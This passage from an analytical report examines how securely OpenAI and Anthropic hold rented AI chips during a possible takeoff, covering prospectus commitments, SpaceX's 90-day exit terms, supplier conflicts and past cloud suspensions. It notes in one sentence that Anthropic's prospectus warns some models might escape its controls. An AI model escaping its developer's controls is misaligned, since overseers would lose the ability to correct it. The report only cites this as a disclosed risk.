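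Long take-or-pay contracts can be nearly as good as ownership for this purpose. OpenAI's payments to Oracle run to about the end of 2031 and its last CoreWeave order runs to May 2031, so a takeoff of one or two years starting in 2027 would end before either contract does. The suppliers also need OpenAI. Oracle reported $664 billion of contracted future revenue in September 2026, and OpenAI accounts for over 40% of it if its $300 billion is mostly still to come. Oracle has borrowed heavily on the strength of that revenue, so driving OpenAI away would hurt it badly.

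This argument is weaker while chips are scarce. In the summer of 2026, Oracle renewed or resold its expiring rentals of older GPUs for 20% more, though most of the chips were at least four years old (Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*). Oracle could probably have found another tenant for Abilene. A developer that owned four-year-old chips would have kept them without paying higher rent.

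The larger difference between owning and renting chips is financial. A developer that has paid for its chips can keep using them through a year of poor revenue. OpenAI has to pay $60 billion a year to Oracle alone, and it could lose the chips if it misses payments. If it moved chips from paying customers to research during a takeoff, it would lose some of the income it uses to rent them.

The opposing view is that OpenAI's suppliers can block its plans. For chips already running, the main risk comes from the companies that physically control them, chiefly Microsoft and Oracle. Microsoft is a large shareholder, which gives it a reason to keep OpenAI going, but it is also a possible rival with a licence to OpenAI's models, so it has less to lose if OpenAI falls behind. The opposing view is right about chips that have yet to arrive, which several parties could delay without breaking a contract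 with OpenAI. Oracle could run short of money, Nvidia could supply other customers first, or a state could refuse a power permit.

OpenAI has spread its contracts across more suppliers, which makes it less likely to lose all its compute but more likely to lose some of it. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of pulling out in a given year, independently of the others. With one supplier, OpenAI has a 10% chance of losing everything. With four equal suppliers, it has a 34% chance of losing at least a quarter of its compute, but only a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing it all. The average loss is 10% in both cases. A developer that can continue its research on part of its fleet should much prefer having four suppliers, and OpenAI has moved in that direction since the end of 2024, when it rented mostly from Microsoft.

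Oracle, Microsoft and CoreWeave are not really independent suppliers, though. All three depend on Nvidia for most of the chips they rent to OpenAI, and if OpenAI ran out of money, its contracts with all three would be at risk at the same time.

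## Anthropic's compute: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and its own leased sites

Outsiders know more about Anthropic's compute contracts than about OpenAI's, because Anthropic had to describe them to investors before it listed its shares in November 2026. It filed its prospectus (Form S-1) on 26 October and amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November. Anthropic rents TPUs and Trainium chips as well as GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, so trouble at Nvidia would hurt it less than it would hurt OpenAI. But it depends on its three main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it.

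### The commitments in the prospectus

Anthropic has promised each of the three cloud companies a minimum payment over the life of the contract, whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) takes the minimums from the 2 November amendment. The other large items in the table come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The two smallest come from suppliers' announcements, which *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares with the prospectus.

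| Supplier | Amount | Period | Chips | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Mainly TPUs | Serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Google and other providers | $125–150 billion, estimated | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | TPUs | Payment depends on delivery and deployment |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Mainly Trainium | Serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
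| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Probably Nvidia GPUs | The same, or capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Nvidia GPUs | 90 days' notice by either side, after an initial term ending in early 2027 |
| Lessors for Anthropic Direct | $125.2 billion, without interest | Five years | Probably TPUs for the most part | Unclear |
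| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | Seven years | Unclear | Unclear |
| CoreWeave | $6.8 billion, reported | Several years | Probably Nvidia GPUs | Unclear |

The amounts are still moving. Google's minimum was about $114.5 billion in the October prospectus and almost $7 billion higher a week later.

For a takeoff estimate, it matters most whether the owner of the chips can leave the contract when the developer hasn't breached it. Anthropic's disclosures about the three clouds mostly concern whether Anthropic can leave, which is what its investors need to know. Rijo's list of the October filing's 33 exhibits includes financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google and a chip lease, but no cloud contract with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Outsiders therefore can't check the cloud contracts' clauses on suspension, exclusive use or replacement hardware, though they can check such clauses in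 CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI.

The three cloud contracts probably bind the suppliers too, though this is an inference from the structure of the deals. Few customers would commit to minimum payments over seven to ten years if the supplier could leave at will, and in the SpaceX contracts, where Anthropic can leave on short notice, SpaceX can too. If so, the cloud contracts belong with the take-or-pay deals on the scale of agreements.

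### Why the published totals differ

Early totals came from adding up individual deals. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* counted agreements with SpaceX, Google and others. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story published by KSL, used a confidential draft of the prospectus and reported deals with six partners worth at least $518 billion over a decade.

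Anthropic left the totals blank in the table of contractual commitments in its October prospectus, so reporters calculated their own from the text. Forlini added $417 billion of deals, which start in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to 20 years, to the $125–150 billion estimate for later TPU capacity, for a total of $542–567 billion.

She dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which can't be right if it includes the Google and Amazon minimums, since Anthropic signed those contracts in March and April 2026. The $417 billion looks more like a later total for leases that have not yet begun, which stood at $321.4 billion in June. If so, her total leaves out the minimums for the three clouds. Adding those minimums, about $269 billion as of October, would bring it to a little over $800 billion, close to the "roughly $800b" in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

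Anthropic filled in the table in November, with a total of $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The total covers purchases and leases of every kind, mostly for compute and related infrastructure. It excludes the estimate for later TPU capacity, which would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

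A tally by AIStockWire is the best guide to how much of its commitments Anthropic could cancel. It counts contracts at face value and includes upper limits such as SpaceX's. Of $671.5 billion for Anthropic, it lists $441.7 billion, about two-thirds, as non-cancellable, including the minimums for the three clouds, and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. The $229 billion difference between this tally and Anthropic's own total is probably mostly leases for buildings and power.

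### From dollars to chips

The number of chips that Anthropic's minimum payments will buy depends on the price. Spread evenly over each contract, the minimums come to about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft, or $34 billion in all. That would rent about 2.3 million H100e at the $1.70 per H100e-hour that OpenAI paid in 2025, but fewer than 900,000 at the $4.50 that Google will probably pay SpaceX. Much of Anthropic's money goes on TPUs and Trainium chips, which should cost less than Nvidia's, so 2.3 million is likely to be closer if the contracts fix their prices.

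Most of the $900.9 billion also comes due too late to matter for a takeoff that starts in 2027, so using the total to measure Anthropic's strength that year would overstate it many times over. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and about $381 billion from October 2027 through the end of 2030, an average of some $117 billion a year. Substantially all of the rest, about half of the total, is due between 2031 and 2045.

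The payments Anthropic has promised for the next year are still about 1.8 times its recent spending on compute and infrastructure, which was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion a year. The payments depend on the capacity being delivered. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned, and its contract with Anthropic only started in November.

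Anthropic has been cautious about long commitments. According to EconoTimes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth so that it can still pay if demand falls short. As a result, it has to find chips quickly when demand is higher. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute and went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. That purchase was about half of the third quarter's compute bill. The SpaceX contracts, which began at $1.25 billion a month, probably account for most of the $5 billion.

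The chips that Anthropic added fastest in 2026 came on the weakest contract terms, so any count of the compute it can rely on a year from now should exclude many of them.

Anthropic is unlikely to lose chips by missing payments during a short takeoff. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its stock market listing. Even with no revenue, that would cover almost two years of the payments it has promised, at the following year's rate. Anthropic could therefore move chips from serving customers to research for a while and still pay its suppliers. OpenAI, which owes $60 billion a year to Oracle alone, would find this harder.

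### Project Rainier

Project Rainier, the group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, has its main campus in Indiana. Amazon owns the Trainium2 chips there and runs the buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had about 670,000 H100e by mid-2026, about 40% of Anthropic's total of 1.7 million on the most cautious count. If the Mississippi site also serves Anthropic, Amazon was supplying about half of that total.

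No published contract gives Anthropic the whole campus, but three kinds of evidence suggest that it is at least the main user. The clearest comes from Amazon, which announced in October 2025 that the site was running and described Anthropic as the company using it to build and run its models. Amazon expected Anthropic to be using more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of that year. By early 2026, Amazon had deployed only about 1.4 million of these chips in total.

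The power figures are consistent with this, because without the campus's 600 megawatts the identified sites fall short of the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo. There is also no sign of another outside customer using Trainium2 on this scale in 2025. Anthropic may not be the only user, because Amazon may use the same chips to run some of Anthropic's models for its own cloud customers.

The chips are Amazon's in the sense that Amazon would keep them if the contract ended, but they speed up Anthropic's research. A count by user should therefore assign the whole campus to Anthropic, less roughly a tenth for partner-hosted inference.

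Having a single tenant makes Amazon and Anthropic depend on each other. Software for Nvidia's GPUs needs a lot of work before it runs well on Trainium, so Amazon could not quickly rent a whole campus of these chips to someone else. That gives Anthropic some protection against a sudden price rise. Anthropic has adapted its own software to Trainium and would lose part of that work by leaving. Amazon's position has strengthened a little since OpenAI also agreed to use Trainium. Amazon now has $248 billion of contracts from the two developers, including $138 billion from OpenAI, and could in principle offer one developer's capacity to the other.

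Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon runs until April 2036, when the chips now in Indiana will be more than ten years old. Amazon will have replaced them long before then, so the contract is better understood as a claim on successive generations of Amazon's capacity than on these particular chips. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes the April 2026 agreement as up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium2 and Trainium3. Even if all 5 gigawatts were Trainium2, that would be about 3.8 million H100e. But 5 gigawatts is a maximum, so a forecaster should add this capacity one building at a time, as with Stargate.

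### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic wants to depend less on suppliers that are also competitors. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, partners find the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment inside them. It began signing leases and purchase commitments for the programme around the end of September 2026. The lease payments total $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest, or about $25 billion a year. That is almost three-quarters of the three clouds' combined yearly minimums. Anthropic expects the programme's share of its compute investment to grow.

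Broadcom is the main equipment partner. On the day Anthropic published its prospectus, four financial firms announced a $63 billion special-purpose vehicle that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic (Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026)). Deliveries start in 2027. The vehicle works like the earlier one that owns Anthropic's TPUs, but is almost twice the size. At the earlier vehicle's prices, it would buy around 1.8 gigawatts, or about 2.5 million H100e if the chips were TPUv7s. It is unclear how much of the $125.2 billion is rent to this vehicle.

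The buildings belong to other companies. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, TeraWulf reported in July a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at Hawesville, Kentucky, for delivery between late 2027 and early 2028. Anthropic holds that lease itself, whereas Fluidstack holds the one at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site. Unlike an ordinary cloud customer, Anthropic should therefore be able to dismiss whoever runs the machines in Kentucky and keep the building and the chips until their leases end.

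A direct lease also gives Anthropic some rights that cloud rental doesn't. The landlord has no AI models of its own, so it has no use for the chips and little to gain from watching Anthropic's work. Anthropic warned investors that cloud suppliers may learn enough about its operations to "inform their competitive strategies". It can largely choose who sees its own sites.

Global Data Center Hub notes that some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. When the chip leases end, Anthropic will still have a building with a grid connection or power plant, where it can install new chips. Difficulty getting electricity delays many new sites, including several of OpenAI's, so long-term control of a powered building could be worth more than long-term control of chips that age quickly.

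Under Anthropic Direct, the lessor, not Anthropic, owns the chips and gains or loses from their price when the lease ends. Broadcom and Google still decide Anthropic's place among other customers in the queue for new chips. Broadcom's position would be strong here too if Anthropic defaulted, since it has promised to support the equipment's resale value up to the amount of the senior debt. Rijo found that the notes Broadcom accepts in place of rent carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that this lending creates potential conflicts of interest, Dina (2026) reported in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*.

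The programme replaces dependence on three rivals with dependence on Broadcom, which supplies the chips, leases them out and lends money. Broadcom is a safer partner in a takeoff because it does not build leading AI models, whereas a rival might want the chips for itself. But little of this capacity will exist in 2027. Anthropic Direct should provide almost no compute beyond any racks already running if a takeoff starts early that year, though it could be a large part of the fleet if one starts in 2028.

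### Do the suppliers' shares tie them to Anthropic?

Amazon has the most to lose if Anthropic fails. It invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and about $5 billion more in 2026, and valued the holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September. The holding includes notes that Amazon values at $146.2 billion and Anthropic at $130.5 billion. With either valuation, the holding is worth about twice the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with Amazon over ten years. If losing chips reduced Anthropic's value by 5%, Amazon would lose about $12 billion on paper, which is more than a year of Anthropic's minimum payments.

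The suppliers also have other reasons to cooperate with Anthropic. All three clouds use its models in their own business or products, so limiting Anthropic's chip supply would hurt some of their own customers. Anthropic's minimum commitment is about 19% of the future revenue that Amazon's cloud business had under contract at the end of September, and Amazon's lenders and investors presumably count on it.

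The partners' shares give them little control over Anthropic. They mostly hold non-voting Class N shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust elects the majority of the board. The agreements limit Amazon to 12% of Anthropic and Google to 14.99%, though each investor may waive its own limit. Neither could order Anthropic to rent its chips, or to do anything else, as an ordinary large shareholder might.

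Amazon's leverage over Anthropic comes from money it has offered but not yet paid. Amazon has agreed to provide up to another $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each available when the companies reach a compute capacity milestone. The facility ends 30 months after Anthropic's stock market listing, which would be May 2029. Anthropic gets the money sooner if it takes more of Amazon's chips, and a delay in Amazon's construction could hold up both the chips and the money.

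Google offers Anthropic up to $20 billion until December 2030. Access to the money depends on revenue targets and on conditions in some of Anthropic's compute agreements with third parties. Google may defer the part linked to the targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the exhibits, so it is hard to tell how easily Google could refuse to provide the money.

This leverage is modest at present. The two offers total $35 billion, compared with the $131.9 billion Anthropic already had, and it had drawn none of Google's money by the end of June. The offers would matter more if a takeoff came after a year of heavy losses.

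A more serious doubt is that a stake of 12% or 15% may be too small to keep a rival supplying chips when they become very valuable. Suppose Google rents Anthropic a block of TPUs for $2 billion a year, and using the block for research would add $10 billion to either company's value. If Anthropic keeps the chips, Google earns $2 billion in rent and at most $1.5 billion through its shares. If Google DeepMind uses them, Google gains the whole $10 billion. The shares narrow the gap only a little, so Google's other reasons to keep supplying Anthropic have to come from the contract, the damages for breaking it, and its reputation with other cloud customers. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own compute needs first.

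A forecaster who treats investment in Anthropic as a sign that a supplier is reliable should give the most credit to Amazon and the least to Microsoft. Amazon's own models have trailed the leaders', so it has less to gain from using the chips itself, and its main alternative would be to sell the capacity to a customer who paid more. Google has a leading AI lab and the strongest reason to want its chips back. Microsoft has more reason to favour OpenAI, because it has a large stake in OpenAI and a licence to its models, while its stake in Anthropic is probably far smaller.

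Suppliers without a large stake in Anthropic can be just as dependent on it. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's annual payment commitment to each supplier with that supplier's revenue. The commitment equals 1.5% of revenue for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Google's parent, Alphabet, 39% for Akamai and Broadcom, and 63% for SpaceX. For the neocloud Nscale, it is about 23 times current revenue. Losing Anthropic would seriously harm Nscale, whereas Amazon would lose little revenue and be affected mainly through its stake in Anthropic.

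Amazon and Google can sell down their stakes now that Anthropic is listed, because their Class N shares generally become ordinary voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. The supply contracts run until 2033 and 2036. A supplier could sell its shares long before then and still own the chips. Only the contract would then bind it to Anthropic.

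## Whether an owner could take rented chips back in time

SpaceX could take chips back from Anthropic more easily than any other large supplier could, because it can end its contracts on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. It also has a use for the chips, since it bought xAI in February 2026 and trains Grok models at the newer of the two data centres it owns near Memphis.

A forecaster can test each block of rented chips by first finding the earliest date on which the owner could lawfully end the developer's access. If the takeoff would be over by then, the chips count in full. If not, the forecaster considers whether the owner would want to end access, given what it could do with the chips and what it would lose in damages, rent and reputation. The forecaster also checks whether anything, such as a suspension for misuse or a government order, could cut access sooner than the notice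 period allows.

### What SpaceX and Anthropic agreed in May

SpaceX and Anthropic signed their first agreements on 3 May 2026. Three days later Anthropic announced that it was renting all of Colossus 1, the older Memphis site, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. On 20 May, SpaceX disclosed in the filing for its stock market listing that Anthropic would pay a lower fee in May and June, then $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the total, but either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to the passage of the filing that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted. On that wording, SpaceX could have given notice on the day it signed and had the chips back by early August.

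Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, then described a slightly longer commitment. "This is a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter," he wrote on X on 28 May, in a post that Gizmodo quoted. He added that SpaceX had asked for the short term. A few days later he said this was because he thought SpaceX "might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Campbell's *Elon Musk's Very Loud IPO Quiet Period* pointed out that the 180 days were missing from the prospectus, and SpaceX added an initial period soon afterwards.

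The version in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), dated 3 June, lets either side give 90 days' notice of termination after the first three months. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so the two accounts agree if Musk included the notice period. If he meant 180 days before anyone could give notice, the earliest exit would have been late January 2027 instead of early November 2026.

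SpaceX described leaving the Anthropic agreements as a practical option. When the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, asked why it had not filed the agreements as exhibits, SpaceX replied that it did not depend on them, since it could easily find other customers for the chips or use them for its own models. It also said that either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences", which means SpaceX would owe Anthropic no damages. It told investors that the arrangement let it move capacity to its own projects if needed.

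Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google were worth roughly $75 billion over their full terms, but that in June they bound the customers to pay at most about $9 billion, covering three months of Anthropic's rent and six of Google's. Adding Anthropic's initial three months raises the total to about $13 billion. That is close to the $14.1 billion of contracted sales that SpaceX reported for the cloud agreements it signed that quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). SpaceX therefore seems to count less than a fifth of the contracts' full value as firm in its accounts.

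### Musk's claim that he could reclaim the chips

Shortly after the deal, Musk also wrote on X that SpaceX reserved "the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI did things that harm humanity. Willison reproduced the post in full.

It is doubtful that Anthropic agreed to this. Fortune (2026) reported that the statement came in a reply on X and was not in the press release, and Euronews (2026) found no confirmation that it was in the contract. Some accounts still treated it as a contract term. For example, *Anthropic's compute week*, in the newsletter sensemaker, referred to a "reclaim clause" but cited only Musk's post. SpaceX's June description of the agreements includes the 90-day exit but no right to reclaim compute, and the terms that Cape Fear Advisors later quoted from Anthropic's prospectus include no such right either. The agreements are still unpublished, so a similar rule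 could be in an acceptable use policy. On present evidence, the post is better read as a statement of what Musk might do than as a description of the contract.

SpaceX can end the contract on 90 days' notice without giving a reason, so a right to reclaim the chips would matter only if SpaceX could use it immediately or during the months when neither side may give notice. Willison presumed that Musk would decide for himself what counted as harm, which is probably right in practice because Musk controls about 82% of SpaceX's votes.

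Musk's attitude to Anthropic has changed quickly. He used to call the company "Misanthropic". By May he was impressed by what its senior staff had told him about safety, and in July he promised not to sabotage it, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). Neither the threat nor the promise binds SpaceX, so a forecaster should give little weight to either.

### The October amendments

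The two companies have since rewritten the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's June terms with those in Anthropic's October prospectus. Anthropic now pays up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. Its rent should reach about $3.1 billion a month, two and a half times the June rate, in December, when it expects SpaceX to have delivered all the capacity. The 90-day exit remains, but it now follows a non-cancellable term, which ends in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

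The $120.5 billion is a maximum, which Anthropic can reduce or cancel under certain conditions (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026). From the start of December, Anthropic must pay for at most seven months, or about $22 billion.

The table gives the earliest date SpaceX could have taken back the chips under each version of the terms. The last row is for Google, which also rents chips from SpaceX.

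| Customer and terms | First date for giving notice | Earliest loss of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as published on 20 May | May 2026 | Early August 2026 |
| Anthropic, as published on 3 June | Early August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic, October terms, first agreement | January 2027 | April 2027, or 1 May at the latest |
| Anthropic, October terms, second agreement | March 2027 | Between 30 May and 29 June 2027 |
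| Google | 1 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 |

These dates assume that neither side can give notice until the non-cancellable term has ended, which is how Cape Fear Advisors reads Anthropic's filing. If SpaceX could give notice earlier, to take effect on the day the term ends, it could take back the first block of chips in January and the second in March.

### How much of a takeoff 90 days would cover

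In early December 2026, Anthropic could count on the chips under the first agreement for another four to five months, and those under the second for six to seven. If a six-month takeoff began on 1 January 2027, SpaceX could take back the chips under the first agreement about halfway through, but not those under the second until the last month. If the takeoff began after March 2027, Anthropic could be sure of keeping the chips for only three months.

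SpaceX would also have to realise that a takeoff had begun. If it realised this after two months and gave notice at once, it would get the chips at the end of the fifth month. Anthropic would then lose them for only the last month of a six-month takeoff, but for seven months of a one-year takeoff and 19 months of a two-year takeoff. So the notice period would protect Anthropic reasonably well if SpaceX reacted to a very fast takeoff, but poorly if it reacted to a slower one. It would give no protection if SpaceX had given notice beforehand for ordinary business reasons, such as training a new Grok model.

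Three months is also too short to build a replacement data centre. SpaceX told investors that it brought the first cluster at Colossus 1 online in 122 days and the first at Colossus 2 in 91, much faster than usual in the industry. Musk has since said that SpaceX takes eight to nine months to build a whole data centre and that its competitors take two and a half years. Anthropic would have to find chips already running elsewhere, and during a takeoff their owners could ask almost any price.

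### Raising the price instead

The venture investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued on an episode of the *All-In* podcast released on 8 November that SpaceX might prefer to use the exit to charge more. If data centre capacity became scarcer, he said, SpaceX could end the agreements and sign new ones at two or three times the price, and Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. He expected scarcity because newly elected Democratic governors might withdraw tax breaks for data centres and slow construction.

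Musk replied on X that evening that the clause works both ways, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026, in Chinese). He said that if compute became plentiful and cheap, SpaceX's revenue would fall too, and that neither side should complain about how the bet turned out.

Musk is right that Anthropic can leave the contract as easily as SpaceX can, but SpaceX's right to leave would be worth more in a takeoff. Leaving benefits Anthropic when chips are cheap and SpaceX when they are scarce, and chips would become very scarce if AI systems could use more of them to speed up research. This is a hold-up problem, and the October terms set the first day on which SpaceX can reopen the price.

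Palihapitiya probably overstated how little choice Anthropic would have. Anthropic rents far more computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft than from SpaceX, under long contracts, and IT之家 noted that if those suppliers delivered sooner than expected, Anthropic could be the one to renegotiate. SpaceX's threat to leave is believable only if someone else would pay more or SpaceX wants the chips for itself. SpaceX has told the regulator that both are possible.

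A higher price would affect a takeoff estimate much less than a withdrawal would, because Anthropic would keep the chips. At three times the December rate, Anthropic would pay about $9.3 billion a month, which is $74 billion a year more than it pays now. It could pay that for a year from the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September, but doing so would use up more than half of them.

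### What SpaceX would give up

The rent is now a large part of SpaceX's income. Its report for the third quarter of 2026 lists a "Customer B" that supplied about $5 billion, or 34.5%, of its $14.6 billion revenue. Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At the December rate, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter and Google nearly $2.8 billion. If SpaceX's other revenue stayed level, the two would provide about 56% of the total. This is consistent with *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), which states that SpaceX makes more than half its money from renting out compute.

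SpaceX is also putting paying tenants ahead of its own AI work. Udinmwen reported that Musk had sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, which makes images and video, and had warned engineers that wasting GPUs could get them fired. SpaceX would gain little from taking back the older site anyway, because its mix of chip types reportedly made it unsuitable for training Grok.

If SpaceX took the chips back from Anthropic to use for Grok, it would lose all the rent. If it rented them to another developer instead, it would lose only the difference if the new rent were lower, and would gain if it were higher. So another developer that urgently needs chips is a bigger threat to Anthropic's SpaceX capacity than Grok is, at least while Grok trails the leading models. OpenAI, Google and Meta could all afford to bid.

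### Google as SpaceX's tenant

Google's $920-million-a-month agreement with SpaceX, signed in June 2026, runs to June 2029. If SpaceX had not delivered all 110,000 GPUs by 30 September, Google could have left after a one-month grace period or paid less for fewer chips (Babu, 2026, *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO*). SpaceX had no matching right, but from the end of December either side may leave on 90 days' notice.

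The Next Web reported that Google called this bridge capacity to meet growing demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses. Losing it would therefore mostly hurt Google's sales. Google would lose about 280,000 H100e, a small amount compared with the 5 million it owned at the end of 2025. It could replace the lost capacity from its own fleet, which Anthropic couldn't do. Musk says Google wants more SpaceX compute (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

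The deal is also the best available evidence of how Google behaves as an owner when it runs short of chips. Google was renting TPUs to Anthropic at the time, and could have tried to get some of them back or offered Anthropic less new capacity. Instead, it paid another rival about $4.50 per H100e-hour for Nvidia chips and committed more TPUs to Anthropic in the same year. But Google needed the extra chips to serve customers, and it might act differently if they could decide which lab was ahead.

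### Cloud companies with their own AI labs

Anthropic warned investors about this conflict in its prospectus. Amazon, Google and Microsoft need compute for their own AI products, and could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reported. The warning deserves only moderate weight. Companies about to sell shares describe every risk they can think of, partly because investors may sue over one they left out. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) counted about 94 pages of such risks out of roughly 300.

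A supplier could put its own needs first without breaking a contract by giving its own lab the newest chips, delivering a promised building late, fixing its own broken racks before a customer's, or refusing to renew. These actions would slow the growth of Anthropic's fleet but would not remove chips Anthropic is already using, which would provide most of the computing power that matters in a takeoff of a year or less.

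Google has the strongest motive to go further. About half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and Epoch AI's central estimate is that about 1.1 million H100e of that half served customers other than DeepMind at the end of 2025. Giving those 1.1 million H100e to DeepMind would have raised the lab's compute by about 70%, from 1.58 million to about 2.7 million H100e.

That is the most Google could gain, and Anthropic was only one of the customers. If Google wanted the chips, it would start with on-demand capacity, reservations about to expire, and machines running its own less urgent products, all of which it could take lawfully. It would get to Anthropic's TPUs late, if at all, because Anthropic's contract runs until July 2033 and very probably binds Google too.

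If a takeoff had tripled the price of compute, breaking its contract with Anthropic might cost Google roughly $50 billion for each year of capacity it took back, or an eighth of the annual revenue of its parent, Alphabet. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average $16.5 billion a year, so replacing a year of capacity would cost Anthropic $49.5 billion. Google might owe the difference of $33 billion and would also lose the rent. A company that expected to win a takeoff might well pay that. A court would also probably set the damages long after the takeoff was over, and a cap like the one in CoreWeave's contracts could make them much smaller.

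Google's small stake in Anthropic would do little to deter it from taking back the chips Anthropic rents, but concern for its reputation might. Google's other cloud customers, many of which also compete with some part of Google, would see that it had taken capacity back from one of its largest tenants. Amazon has an even stronger reason to protect its reputation, because OpenAI has promised it $138 billion and would notice how it treated Anthropic.

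Anthropic could also ask a court to stop the withdrawal and would have an answer within weeks. So the cloud contracts give real protection during a takeoff, even if damages would come too late to help. The protection is weakest where Google could say it was following the contract, which is how suppliers have cut customers off in the past.

### Suspension for misuse

Cloud companies have cut off customers in far less than 90 days. On a Saturday in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, that it would stop hosting the site late the next day. It cited 98 posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued that Monday, arguing that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. Ten days later, a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler found another host and returned in mid-February, after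 about five weeks offline.

Microsoft's action against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was slower and narrower. In August 2025 *The Guardian* and two partner publications reported that the unit was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review and on 25 September, seven weeks after the report, announced that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. It left the Israeli military's other contracts in place. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the unit's data.

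| Case | Time from complaint to cut-off | What the customer lost | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Parler, 2021 | About a day after the final warning | Everything | Posts that broke Amazon's use rules |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Seven weeks | Some storage and AI services | Mass surveillance of civilians |

In both cases the customer had broken, or appeared to have broken, the supplier's rules, and the supplier was under public pressure. Neither supplier wanted the machines for itself. Parler was also a tiny customer compared with Anthropic, which owes Amazon at least $11 billion a year. The cases show that a supplier with standard terms and a plausible complaint can act within days and win in court. They are weak evidence of whether a supplier would make up a complaint to get its chips back.

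Anthropic's prospectus warns that people could use its models to write malware and attack infrastructure, and that some of its models might escape its controls. A cloud company that wanted its chips back could cite a serious incident of either kind if it had a broad acceptable use policy. Whether that would be enough depends largely on the wording of the contract. CoreWeave gave up the right to end OpenAI's agreement over misuse, but the suspension terms in Anthropic's contracts are secret, which is the largest gap in any estimate of how secure Anthropic's access to its chips is.

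A customer of Anthropic's size presumably negotiated more than Parler's click-through terms. It probably insisted on a warning and time to fix the problem, as OpenAI did with CoreWeave. Losing access for a few weeks would also do less damage than losing it permanently, unless it happened during a large training run.

### Pressure from governments

A government can end a contract even when both sides want to keep it. Most large cloud contracts probably let the supplier interrupt service to obey a regulator, as CoreWeave's with OpenAI does. The US Defense Production Act has long let the president put government orders ahead of a company's other contracts, and it protects a company that obeys from claims by the customers who lose out. Such an order could move chips to a military project within weeks.

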